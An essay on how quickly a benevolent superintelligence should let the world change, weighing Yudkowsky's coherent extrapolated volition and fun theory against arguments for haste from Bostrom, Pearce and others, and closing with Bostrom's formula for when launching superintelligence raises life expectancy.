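# How fast a benevolent superintelligence should let the world change

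## The question and where it comes from

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at science, engineering, planning and nearly everything else that takes thought. Most writing on the subject is about whether anyone could build one safely. A smaller body of work is about how quickly a superintelligence should let the world change if it is benevolent, meaning that it reliably wants what is good for people. Such an AI might end most diseases within a year or two and start remaking economies and governments soon after. Or it might hold much of that back and let people make these changes themselves over decades or centuries.

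The question comes mainly from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal to give a superintelligence. Between December 2008 and January 2009 he wrote a series of essays on fun theory, his name for the study of what would make a very good future worth living in. In both works he discusses the pace of change, meaning how quickly health, technology, institutions and minds become different, and leans towards slowness, though speed is not the main subject of either.

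### What the question takes for granted

The question makes a large assumption, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be benevolent. Yudkowsky ranked choosing a good goal as only moderately difficult. He thought the hard part was finding a design that would not wipe out humanity by default. He considered speculation about the world after success so distracting that members of the SL4 mailing list had to donate to the institute before arguing about what kind of world his proposal would create. A donation of $10 allowed them to argue about it for 48 hours, and $200 for a year.

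A further premise is that no rival can stop or overtake the AI. A patient benevolent AI might lose to a hasty hostile one, so a rival would give it reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with how much change people can take. The last premise is that the AI could change almost everything within years. A weaker system would have to wait for drug trials and construction, but this one can choose its pace, so if it delays ending a disease it could end now, people will die because of that choice.

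This question is separate from the current dispute over how fast companies should build AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) because AI that helps to build its successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), rejects a pause and proposes legal speed limits on that kind of self-improvement. That dispute concerns AI whose benevolence is in doubt, so a person can consistently want AI built slowly and still want it to act at full speed once there is one that people can trust.

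### Four kinds of change

The right speed probably depends on the change, because the changes such an AI could make would require very different things of people.

Removing death and disease would at first require the least adjustment from people. A cured patient goes home to the same town and family, with the same opinions as before. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and the AI in this question would presumably need less time.

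New technology and wealth affect more of ordinary life by changing what people do all day, which skills are worth having, and how much of the machinery around them they can still understand.

New social rules cover law, property, family, government and custom. Such a change can be an improvement and still look like a disaster to the people who first see it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and that some might begin to doubt abolition if it led to this.

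Altered minds are the strangest case, because the change affects the faculties a person would use to judge it. In *31 Laws of Fun*, a short summary of the fun-theory essays, Yudkowsky (2009) calls tampering with brains and personalities "way more fraught" than tampering with bodies and environments. He advises looking for a change in the environment first, and preferring small changes to the mind over big ones.

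These categories overlap. Many possible changes to memory, for example, fall between restoring it in a woman with dementia, which is medicine, and doubling it in a healthy woman, which is not. Ending ageing would also eventually force new social rules, at least on pensions and inheritance. The division is still useful because an AI could move fast on disease and slowly on minds, and an argument for haste on disease may not apply to minds at all.

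### Fred and the two boxes

Asking people what pace they want would not settle the question, partly because they disagree and few of them would understand the options. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal is an attempt to define what it means to help people when what they ask for differs from what they want.

Yudkowsky's example is a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A. The diamond is in B, and a helper who knows this would not help Fred much by handing him A. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for A his decision. There is also a sense in which Fred wants B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition".

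Even when the helper knows Fred's volition, it still has to decide what to do. Yudkowsky lists several options, including advising Fred to switch, opening both boxes so that he can look, quietly moving the diamond into A, and letting him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time. Fred ends up with the diamond in most of these, but they differ in how much he understands of what happened and how much of it he did himself. Much of the later argument over pace is about these same differences, with humanity in Fred's place.

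The boxes are an easy case, because knowing about B would barely change Fred. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". At short distance, Fred would agree with his extrapolated wish as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need long teaching and argument before it became obvious in hindsight. At long distance, the wish would be incomprehensible to him.

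Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to all of humanity at once. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The example of Fred and the boxes illustrates the first condition. The second covers cases where a person would have found a simpler plan with another week of thought. To illustrate the third, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred plans to murder a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror, so the murder does not count as part of his volition. The last condition is included because people form their views in the company of others, and extrapolating each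 person in isolation would leave that out.

"Coherent" limits the AI to acting where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a website of explanatory articles, gives an example. Nearly all people, once extrapolated, would want protection from an AI that converts them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. A CEV-based AI should therefore prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Agreement also depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are. In the 2004 paper, a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity can offset a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent.

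Some of the paper's rules for weighing wishes bear directly on pace. Steering humanity towards one specific future takes more agreement than ruling one specific future out. Distant, hard-to-predict versions of ourselves get a strong power to warn and only a weak power to command. And where the course of humanity hangs on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. An AI built on these rules would be slow to impose anything new, and quick to block things that people would later regret. (Yudkowsky changed his mind about where these rules belong, as will appear in a moment.)

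The paper gives seven aims for the design:

- to defend living humans, the future of humankind, and "humane nature", his name for what people, being human, wish they were;
- to allow for moral growth, since later generations may look on some ordinary practice of today as people now look on slavery;
- to spare humanity an eternity of wishing that the programmers had chosen differently;
- to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny, which for Yudkowsky means that the programmers get no larger say than anyone else;
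- to give people now alive no motive to fight over what goes into the AI;
- to keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny";
- to help people.

Yudkowsky does not rank these aims, so they don't settle how fast the world should change. Helping people favours speed wherever the help is urgent. Keeping them in charge may favour going slower, if nobody living in a world that an AI has transformed in five years chose it or can steer it. The word "ultimately" also allows a period, of unstated length, in which the AI acts on wishes that no living person has voiced, before people are wise enough to vote on matters directly.

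### A starting procedure, and a guess about the result

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, which he called an "initial dynamic." The AI would use it to work out what humanity wants. The answer might be another kind of AI, a constitution, a legislature, or no AI at all, in which case the system would shut itself down. On this reading, the programmers need only get CEV right enough that humanity's answer can correct their mistakes.

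But CEV could also be a lasting arrangement, a world that people live in with the AI's help. Yudkowsky calls this a "Nice Place to Live" and suggests it might have a few stable rules that everyone can understand and no AI managing the details of individual lives. He deliberately left those features out of the starting procedure because, he wrote, they were guesses, they added complexity, and they tended to be easier to build in than to take out.

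He had not seen the distinction clearly when he began. Partway through the published text, he stops to say that he had been confusing the two purposes and that "This essay is already obsolete!" He now thought that the rules for weighing wishes, which lean towards caution, belonged mainly to the Nice Place to Live, because such a cautious starting procedure might never gather enough agreement to replace itself with something better. He left the correction in the text and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

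"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) contains passages that could be cited in favour of a slow pace. Yudkowsky hopes for a "breathing space to grow up", and he expects humanity to want something like emergency first aid from the AI and to do the rest of the work itself. But he presents these as predictions of what humanity would choose, and the design doesn't set a speed. If people, better informed and after long thought, would want everything changed by next spring, a CEV-based AI should change it by then. So someone can accept CEV without accepting a slow pace, or find the reasons for slowness persuasive and still think CEV unworkable.

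Later writing about CEV is more cautious. Arbital presents it as something to do with an advanced AI only if the AI's makers are extremely confident that they can align it on a complicated goal. It advises that the first such AI should instead carry out a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and offers CEV as a candidate for the next step, one that people who disagree about nearly everything else might endorse in advance. In a 2023 note signed with his initials, Yudkowsky goes further and says that CEV probably was not a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try to implement. CEV is still useful as a standard for what it would mean for an AI to get the pace of change right, even if nobody should try to implement it.

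### Fun theory

An AI that asks what people would want can help them only if there is something worth wanting, which is the subject of fun theory. Yudkowsky (2002) opened *fun theory*, a web page that later essays replaced, with questions such as whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. According to *Fun Theory* on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts the essays, critics including George Orwell had noticed that writers seem unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would actually want to live, and some people treat the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive objection to longer lives or to any much better future. The essays answer by looking for what a good life contains besides comfort: challenge, novelty, other people, and work that one's own strength can accomplish. They warn against maximising any single value, such as pleasure. *31 Laws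 of Fun* suggests testing an imagined utopia by picturing an ordinary day for someone who has been there a while, because news that sounds like paradise to a tired peasant may be much less fun two months later. Two of its other "laws" are about speed. A person's life should keep getting better over time, and people should grow more intelligent only as fast as they can integrate the change.

Yudkowsky also offers fun theory as a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. He argues that the present world is badly arranged even by the standards of freedom, responsibility and self-reliance that people use to excuse its suffering. A world could have plenty of difficulty without having cancer, so fun theory is not a defence of leaving things roughly as they are.

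A benevolent superintelligence seems to risk real harm whether it lets the world change quickly or slowly. People and institutions have a limited capacity to adapt, meaning they can absorb only so much change in a given time while still understanding their world and acting well in it. Past that limit, a change that would have been good at a slower pace may do damage because of its speed, which can be called adaptation harm. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* suggests that even a better world might frighten the people dropped into it, using the example of Benjamin Franklin arriving in the early twenty-first century. A slow pace may protect people from such harm and leave them with some real control over where they are going. But it also has a cost of delay, which is the deaths, suffering and lost good that the AI could have prevented. People who die while the AI waits will not benefit from a better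 world that comes later.

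## The case for slow change

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that if he had one thing to tell humanity after superintelligence arrives, it would be "Take it sloooow." He was answering a reader who worried that an AI built on CEV might let some people affect others without their consent. Yudkowsky had once wanted a world that ruled out even the smallest unwanted contact. He was no longer sure, because he had come to think that this would also remove much of human nature, including some good parts. He wrote that he had become more careful about giving up parts of humanity, and accepted that the reader might call him conservative.

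The advice seems to assume that people who remove an obvious evil may later find that something they valued depended on it. That is a good reason for human reformers to go slowly, but a weaker one for a superintelligence, which could foresee most such losses before it acted. An AI built on CEV would specifically look for changes that people would regret in this way. A strong case for slow change therefore needs reasons that would hold even for an AI that made no mistakes about where its changes would lead.

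One such reason appears in Yudkowsky's answer to Samantha Atkins, another reader, who asked why humanity should accept a solution from outside when it could improve itself. He said the best plan he could imagine was to live for a while in a world that CEV looked after, "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up." People's requests often differ from what they would want if they understood more, as Fred's request for box A did. In the paper, growing up means that the two come closer together, and as they do, people's direct votes can replace the AI's extrapolation. The AI can hold off disasters in the meantime, but it can't do the growing up for people, since a population that simply received the AI's conclusions would be no better at reaching its own. Yudkowsky gives no figure for how long this might take.

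He never fully argued for either remark. Most of the material for such an argument is in the fun-theory essays, which connect speed with several harms and losses.

### Shock at a better world

A society that improves will usually come to accept things its earlier members found disgusting or frightening. People's reactions fit the customs they grew up with, so anyone who meets the improved society all at once will recoil from parts of it. Yudkowsky considers this guaranteed for the world after superintelligence, however good that world is. He compares it to Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. They would object to interracial marriage, and some would see even the end of slavery as federal law forcing a few people's private opinion on every state. He also asks the reader to imagine them watching *The Matrix* or the dancers on MTV.

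In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that the future would shock people alive today if they arrived in it "without slow adaptation". Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life had improved since the eighteenth century, but much of it would disgust him. The past can seem just as strange to people today. Yudkowsky finds films from the 1940s and 1950s more alien than recent ones set in other universes, partly because a man in an old film may slap a woman. He also notes that people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment.

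The changes between 1800 and 2000 were spread over about eight generations, and each had to get used to only part of them. If an AI brought about as much change in five years, the people alive at the start would have to adapt to all of it.

It is less clear that the shock would harm them. A better world would be worth a month of disgust, and *31 Laws of Fun* predicts only that people would be shocked and out of place "at least at first". The harm would have to come from what people do in response. Frightened people might fight a good reform or wreck it. Someone who no longer understands the manners, work and politics around her may stop making plans, or withdraw from public life for good. The essays offer no data on how often fast improvement has these effects.

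Yudkowsky's own use of these examples also supports slow change less than one might expect. He brings up 1800 while discussing whether the programmers should look at the world their AI predicts and be able to stop it. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look once and answer yes or no, and asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Any good future will contain something horrifying, so horror alone would be a bad reason to answer no. Slaves had the most to gain from change in 1800, and a pace gentle enough for their owners would have delayed their freedom.

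By the end of *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky is leaning towards "a loud and scary Future", so long as nobody dies permanently. He had tried to invent, for a story, a better world in which he would feel out of place, and he put in every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. The world had no textbooks, and talking about science in public was as rude as giving away the end of a film. It ended up attracting him so strongly that he had to make an effort to resist it. He began to wonder whether his earlier, more reassuring utopias appealed mainly to people who live in constant danger of death. This is one man's reaction to a world he built himself, and he couldn't repeat the effect, but it suggests that shock can wear off quickly.

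Shock is also poor evidence that anything has improved. Yudkowsky concedes that very few discomforts come from things getting better, and a reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked whether Franklin might be horrified just because parts of the modern world are horrifying. In *utopian hope versus reality*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagines a visitor from the past who sees the good clothes, long lives and cheap travel. The commenter doubts that the visitor would approve of any of the cultural changes, since he would see that "my value system is practically extinct". He objects more to the loss than to the surprise, so a slow pace would not have satisfied him. His values would have died out a little in each generation over the same centuries, and nobody who held them would have remained to object.

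### Growing more intelligent

An AI could also make people think better, but their minds might then outgrow their experience. Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* (2008) begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who can alter what he enjoys. Peer has spent 67 years studying the human brain, written more than three hundred comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. Now he has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because the latest leg taught Peer nothing new.

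His explanation is that people enjoy problems on the border between the trivial and the impossible, and that learning moves the border. As a child he learned from a Rubik's Cube that a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and he couldn't learn that again from a second cube. Someone who stays at one level of intelligence gradually uses up the lessons available there, while a cleverer mind can take on problems that used to be out of reach. New knowledge also has to fit together with the old, and a mind that kept collecting experiences without growing would end up with many disconnected memories.

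The essay argues for a minimum speed. Yudkowsky writes that the good rate of growth is "bounded below" by the need to integrate experience, which means people can become intelligent too slowly as well as too fast. *31 Laws of Fun* sets the upper limit in a single sentence, warning against growing so much smarter so fast that people can't integrate the new intelligence.

That sentence comes without an argument, but one is easy to supply. A woman who went to bed a beginner at chess and woke up stronger than any grandmaster would have missed all the games in between, and her friends at the chess club might soon bore her. Yudkowsky thinks that leaving a level behind is a loss even at a good pace, because nobody will have explored more than a tiny part of what was fun there. If she changes very fast, she explores none of it. She also chose her projects and friends when she found different things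 difficult, so she would need time to find out which of them she still cares about.

Enhancing the brain also carries a physical risk. Each part evolved to work with the others as they are, so strengthening one can upset the balance. Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7, shows how far abilities and personality can shift together. People with it are often talkative and unusually friendly, even with strangers, but have great difficulty with spatial tasks. One hypothesis is that the frontal parts of their brains lose less than the parts that handle shapes, so the frontal signals carry too much weight. A series of upgrades might cause similar problems even if the first went well, because each would take the brain further from the conditions it evolved for.

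Much of this is an engineering problem, and a superintelligence could presumably solve it by adjusting all the affected parts together. People would still need time to get used to changes in their own minds, but that limits the amount of change per year of experience, not per calendar year. A mind that ran a hundred times faster than today's would experience a year in less than four days. The limit also applies only to the person whose mind is changing, so it could justify raising one woman's intelligence gradually but not delaying her neighbour's hip replacement.

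### Altering minds

An AI could alter more of a mind than its intelligence. Yudkowsky's essay *Changing Emotions* (2009) opens with a passage by the novelist Greg Bear, whose narrator lists feelings that only a reconfigured mind can have, such as an opposite of pain that signals healing and growth. New emotions might well belong in a good future, but the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Changing Emotions*, a later post from a rereading of the essays, describes making them as a job for superintelligent help, "slowly and conservatively even then".

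The essay's example is the request "change sex", where the change includes the mind. The request is two words long, but it would require an extraordinarily complex change to a person's thinking. Somebody would have to decide, for instance, what happens to habits, attractions and the feelings attached to old memories, and the person may never have thought about most of these. The AI could make these choices itself, or it could go through them with the person one at a time, which is slow.

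A change to the mind also changes the person who has to judge it. If an AI redesigns a city, people who lived in the old one can compare the two. Peer, in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, can't fairly judge his interest in table legs, because he altered himself to find them fascinating. His contentment doesn't show that the alteration was wise. This helps to explain why *31 Laws of Fun* advises changing surroundings before minds and keeping mental changes small. After a small change, most of the old person remains to judge whether it was a mistake. After a very large one, it may be unclear whether she has survived. If she hasn't, the AI has replaced her with someone else, and neither that person's cheerfulness nor better engineering would make this an improvement for her.

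Small steps protect people less than they seem to. Each step changes the person who approves the next one, so a hundred steps could take her somewhere she would have refused to go at the start. The AI could instead make the early changes temporary, so that after a week or a year she returns to her old mind, remembers the new one, and then decides whether to go back to it. That looks like a better safeguard than gradual change alone, and it would also take time.

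Leaving minds as they are also has risks. Human ancestors lived in bands of about 50 people, according to *31 Laws of Fun*, whereas people today see a constant stream of the exceptionally rich and pretty as if they lived next door. Emotions that suited those small bands now make people unhappy. An AI that kept changing people's surroundings but never their emotions might make this mismatch worse. Slow change could also harm people who want their minds to change. A man with severe depression who asks for relief is asking for a change to his emotions, and a rule that allowed only tiny steps would prolong his depression by months.

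### Improvement and discovery over time

Rapid change might also deprive people of anticipation and discovery. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends that people look forward to improvements without knowing exactly what they will be, so that each is a pleasant surprise. It adds that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out for themselves does not always help. An AI that gave people everything on the first day would leave them with excellent lives but nothing more to look forward to.

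A rough calculation shows how much anticipation and surprise would have to be worth to make up for slower change. Suppose the AI has 100 improvements to give, and each makes every later year of a person's life one point better. If she gets them all at once and lives another 100 years, each year is 100 points better, for a total of 10,000. If she gets one a year, the first year is 1 point better, the second is 2 points better and so on, for a total of 5,050. Anticipation and surprise would have to add about 50 points a year to make up the difference, which is about half the yearly value of all 100 improvements.

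The calculation assumes that the improvements run out. If they don't, the AI can give a great deal now and life can still keep getting better. Yudkowsky offers some reason to hope for this in *Complex Novelty*, where he argues that the range of interesting problems grows as minds grow, fast enough that nobody would want to stay at one level long enough to finish the problems there.

Yudkowsky uses the busy beaver problem as a loose analogy. The problem concerns Turing machines, which are very simple idealised computers, and the task is to find the most steps that a machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. For machines with one to four states the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps, and the lower bound he gives for six states has 2,880 digits. No single program can work out the whole series, which suggests that larger machines keep behaving in ways that no earlier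 insight covers. Yudkowsky calls this only suggestive. If he is right about minds, an AI doesn't need to ration improvement to make it last.

The argument that people should discover things for themselves is harder to set aside, because nobody can discover an answer she has already heard. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky wants an AI that will "shut up and help". He guesses that people would suffer if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, since they ought to invent their own philosophies.

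The question came up again in the comments on *Eutopia is Scary*, where a reader called Doug suggested that textbooks might work like video game walkthroughs, used mainly when stuck. Yudkowsky asked what he would do with a walkthrough for the rest of his life. Doug said he would use it to sort out his job and finances, read any general advice that looked safe, and then lock it in a bank. He thought it might also be worth searching it for a cure for cancer, because "some things are worth doing a little cheating for".

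It seems wrong to withhold cures so that people can discover them for themselves. The pleasure of discovery would go mainly to researchers, while patients, who may never have agreed to it, would suffer from the delay. *31 Laws of Fun* doesn't require such suffering. Its rules allow for a world where touching a hot stove leaves a painful blister, but nobody spends the rest of her life in a wheelchair because she glanced away for two seconds. The AI could often slow science without delaying treatment by giving doctors a working drug and leaving researchers to work out the biology behind it.

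A puzzle might not be worth much to people once the AI has solved it, even if the AI won't discuss the answer. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* imagined a time when people can copy insights directly from one head to another, and argued that learning the old-fashioned way would then bring no "true victory". People still play chess although computers beat the best players long ago, so they might still enjoy working on questions the AI has answered. But many scientists also want to be useful, and the AI would already have done the useful part.

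### Cooperation and stable rules

People depend on knowing roughly how others will behave, and fast change can take that knowledge away even when each change is an improvement. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, has a simple model of the problem called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single game, a player scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. If they may meet again, a player who cheats today can lose the other's cooperation for good. With these scores, cooperating is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one half.

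Now suppose the chance of another round is 90 per cent, but the world may change so much before then that past conduct no longer counts. Once the chance of such an upheaval exceeds about 44 per cent, cheating becomes the better choice, even though the players are as decent as before and the payoffs are the same.

A lender trusts a borrower partly because the courts, the borrower's job and her reputation will probably still be there next year. New technology can disturb arrangements that seem unrelated to it. Cars, for example, let young couples get away from the neighbours who used to keep an eye on them. People work out new customs in time, but if the next disturbance always arrives before they have finished, they may stop knowing which rules anyone else is following.

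This is probably the best argument for changing society slowly. It doesn't depend on squeamishness, and making each person wiser would not be enough to solve the problem. But it supports stable rules more directly than slow change, and a superintelligence could supply those by enforcing agreements, or by keeping property law fixed while technology changed. The few stable rules of Yudkowsky's Nice Place to Live would operate like facts of nature. (His example of such a rule in the present world is that people age, weaken and die, which he would like to reverse.) He thought this would make the future easier to understand than any modern legal system. People there might cope with a lot of new technology, though they would rely on an AI for trust they used to build among themselves.

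Stability also harms some people. In 1800, slavery was a settled institution with well-understood rules, and ending it meant upsetting what a great many people expected from their neighbours and the law.

### Which changes the arguments cover

The arguments bear very unevenly on the four kinds of change that an AI might make.

| Reason to go slowly | Death and disease | Technology and wealth | Social rules | Minds |
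|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Hardly | Somewhat | Strongly | Strongly |
| Time to integrate new intelligence | No | No | No | Strongly |
| Altered judgement and identity | No | No | No | Strongly |
| Improvement and discovery | For the science, not the cure | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Stable conditions for cooperation | Only through longer lives | Where it changes how people deal with each other | Strongly | Where people become hard to predict |

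There are more reasons to go slowly in altering people's minds than in altering anything else. The change could harm the person herself, and her neighbours would have to learn again what she wants and whether they can rely on her.

How much to slow technology depends on the invention. More houses and cheaper energy mostly give people more of what they already understand. For dangerous inventions, *31 Laws of Fun* suggests tying power to understanding, on the theory that people who can build a gun will know what happens if they fire it at their own feet. An AI that gives people the gun removes that protection, so it should make the most dangerous options the hardest to unlock. This would greatly slow some inventions and leave most alone.

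The table lists almost nothing for disease. Ageing is a harder case, because ending it would also force new social rules. Yet many of the effects on society would come slowly even if the cure came overnight. Someone who is 80 on the day ageing ends would not turn 150 for another 70 years. Pension funds would be affected much sooner, but people would have decades to work out how to live alongside the very old, and nobody would have to die of old age in the meantime.

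## The case for acting at once, and what delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A superintelligence that could save nearly all of them would need a very strong reason to wait, because it would be letting people die at about that rate.

People who fail to help a stranger usually have some excuse. Helping would have cost them money or put them in danger, or they didn't know who needed help, or they could save only a few and had to choose. The AI in this question has none of these excuses. It can cure a patient with almost no sacrifice, find out who is ill, and never run out of medicine. If a doctor had a cupboard of free, harmless pills that would each cure one dying patient, and she handed out a tenth of them each year because she thought the town would otherwise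 change too fast, her neighbours would want to know what kind of change could be worse than letting patients die.

This argument requires only that letting someone die is seriously wrong when saving him requires no sacrifice, which most people already believe. It doesn't require letting him die to be as bad as killing him. The only reasons left for waiting are that the people the AI would help might refuse, or that the help might hurt them in some way that slower help would not. One patient's refusal is a good reason not to treat him, but it doesn't justify withholding the cure from patients who haven't refused.

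### The dragon

Bostrom (2005), in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, argues for haste with a story in which a dragon stands for ageing. The dragon demands ten thousand people every evening, rising to a hundred thousand as it grows. People have long since given up fighting it. They carry the victims to its mountain by train and spend a seventh of the economy on managing the tribute. Engineers propose a missile that could kill it. The king's adviser on morality objects that the shortness of life is a blessing and that wanting to escape the dragon is undignified, but a small boy in the audience says he wants his granny back.

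In Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", a missile to kill a man-eating dragon takes twelve years to build. On the night of the launch, the king refuses to recall the last train taking people to be eaten, because a change in the timetable might disturb the dragon. A young man whose father is on board begs him to stop it. The missile works, and the king's first thought is that they could have done it five or ten years earlier. In the story's moral, Bostrom puts deaths from ageing at about 70 a minute, so if a cure takes 25 years instead of 24, more people die in the extra year than live in Canada.

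The adviser's view is easy to criticise, and someone who favours slow change need not share it. He wants the dragon to go on eating people for ever, whereas Yudkowsky, who wrote "Take it sloooow", would like to see ageing reversed.

The king delays once, for a better reason. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells him that everything is ready. Launching that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years, so he tells her to check everything again. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, a four-year setback would mean 146 million deaths. The extra week of checks therefore saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. This reason for waiting depends on the risk that the missile will fail, so it doesn't apply to an AI that already knows its cure works.

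The fable's own ending provides the best reply to it. With the dragon dead, the king tells his courtiers that they now have "time for the slow process of building a better world". According to the moral, the dragon had deformed society so badly that its death leaves "a frightening void", and people will have to work out how to fill lives much longer than seventy years. So the story supports killing the dragon immediately and taking time over what comes next. Killing it is also an unusually simple improvement, because it leaves laws, marriages and opinions as they were. Most changes an AI could make to a society would disturb such things. Still, some social rules, such as slavery, are more like the dragon than the reorganisation that follows its death, and the fable supports ending those at once too.

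### Suffering in people and animals

An AI could also prevent a great deal of suffering that doesn't kill anyone. The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering, and in *The Abolitionist Project* (2007) he predicts that biotechnology will do this for every living thing. Our descendants would still have better and worse moods, but even the worse ones would be far happier than the best experiences people have today. A person could still notice that she had burned her hand or offended a friend, because she would feel less good than before. In a new preface, Pearce (2026) admits that he was perhaps too confident in the original about how fast civilisation would change, though he thinks the evidence for the project is now much stronger.

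Severe pain is a strong reason to act quickly, since a better world next year does nothing for someone in agony now. However, Pearce's proposal combines two kinds of help. Stopping a cancer patient's pain leaves her the same person, and probably more herself. Rewriting people's emotions so that nobody can suffer would alter their minds, and the reasons to go slowly are strongest for changes of that kind. A widow may want her grief to ease and still not want to become someone who couldn't have grieved. An AI could therefore relieve extreme pain straight away and let each adult decide about the rest.

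In *Priorities for reducing suffering*, Vinding agrees with Pearce that minimising suffering should be the overriding moral aim, and that humanity should ideally use biotechnology to abolish it if that proves the best way, but he gives reasons for not making Pearce's project a priority. Priorities matter most when effort is limited, and a superintelligence would have less need to rank genetics, painkillers and poverty because it could work on all three at the same time.

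Animals can't consent to anything, and most of the reasons for changing the world slowly don't apply to them. Hens, for example, have no customs that rapid change could disrupt and no moral education to complete. If humanity takes fifty years to mature morally, people will keep hens in cages for those fifty years. Ending the practice would demand fairly little of people, because an AI could presumably supply meat and eggs that taste the same and involve no animals.

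Wild animals are harder to help. Pearce, in *Conservation Biology Versus Compassionate Biology*, wants people to phase out the cruelties of nature as well, and expects growing computer power to let them manage every cubic metre of the planet. If an AI only stopped lions from hunting, their prey would multiply and starve, so it would have to manage births and food too. A superintelligence could perhaps do this well. But nature would then be like a huge zoo, and many people love nature partly because nobody runs it. They might need time to accept this, but it is hard to see why animals should go on being eaten alive in the meantime.

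How strongly animal welfare favors acting quickly depends on whether the AI's benevolence extends beyond people. If it doesn't, the AI would still help animals because people care about them, and an AI built on CEV would help them as far as better-informed people would want it to. An AI that cared about animals for their own sake would have much stronger reasons to hurry.

### The parallel with the problem of evil

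The case for slow change can sound much like theodicy, with the AI in God's place. One traditional defence of God is that people would never become brave or responsible if he put everything right for them. Yudkowsky rejects this defence, so it looks inconsistent for him to want the AI to give humanity a breathing space to grow up.

In both cases the excuse fails for a great deal of suffering. A child who dies of leukaemia at four doesn't grow from the experience. Her parents might, but nobody would let her die so that they could grow.

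The best reply is that the AI's position differs from God's. A creator could have made people suited to a good world from the beginning, so nobody would have had to adjust to one. The AI arrives after people have formed their marriages, jobs and beliefs around a worse world, and moving them suddenly to a better one might hurt them. Yudkowsky can therefore consistently accept that adaptation harm can excuse an AI's delay while denying that it could excuse a creator's. But this reply justifies delaying only changes that people need time to adjust to, so it gives the AI no reason to let the child with leukaemia die, since she needs no time to get used to being well.

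Some believers argue instead that God has good reasons which human beings can't understand. The same defense of a patient superintelligence has some force, since the question assumes that the AI is benevolent. If it held back a cure, that would itself be evidence that it had a good reason. But this defense doesn't help anyone work out in advance what the AI should do. It would also excuse any delay, so a designer who relied on it could never tell a wise AI from a faulty one.

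### Acting now or never

Bostrom's 2026 paper puts numbers on the choice. He mainly asks whether people should build superintelligence when it might kill them, and he compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

He starts from an average remaining life of 40 years, which is the rounded difference between worldwide life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x*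 can be as high as about 97 per cent.

The general condition for launching it also allows for a change in how good life is:

*x* < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

- *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
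- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

A person with a constant yearly death rate m lives another 1/m years on average, so life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀ and a launch is worth (1 − *x*)·q₁/m₁. Requiring the launch to be worth more and rearranging gives the formula.

A reliably benevolent AI brings no such risk, so *x* is zero. The condition then becomes q₁/q₀ > m₁/m₀, and m₁/m₀ is 40/1,400, or just under 3 per cent. On these figures, immediate change is better than never changing unless it permanently reduces the value of life to less than about 3 per cent of what it is now.

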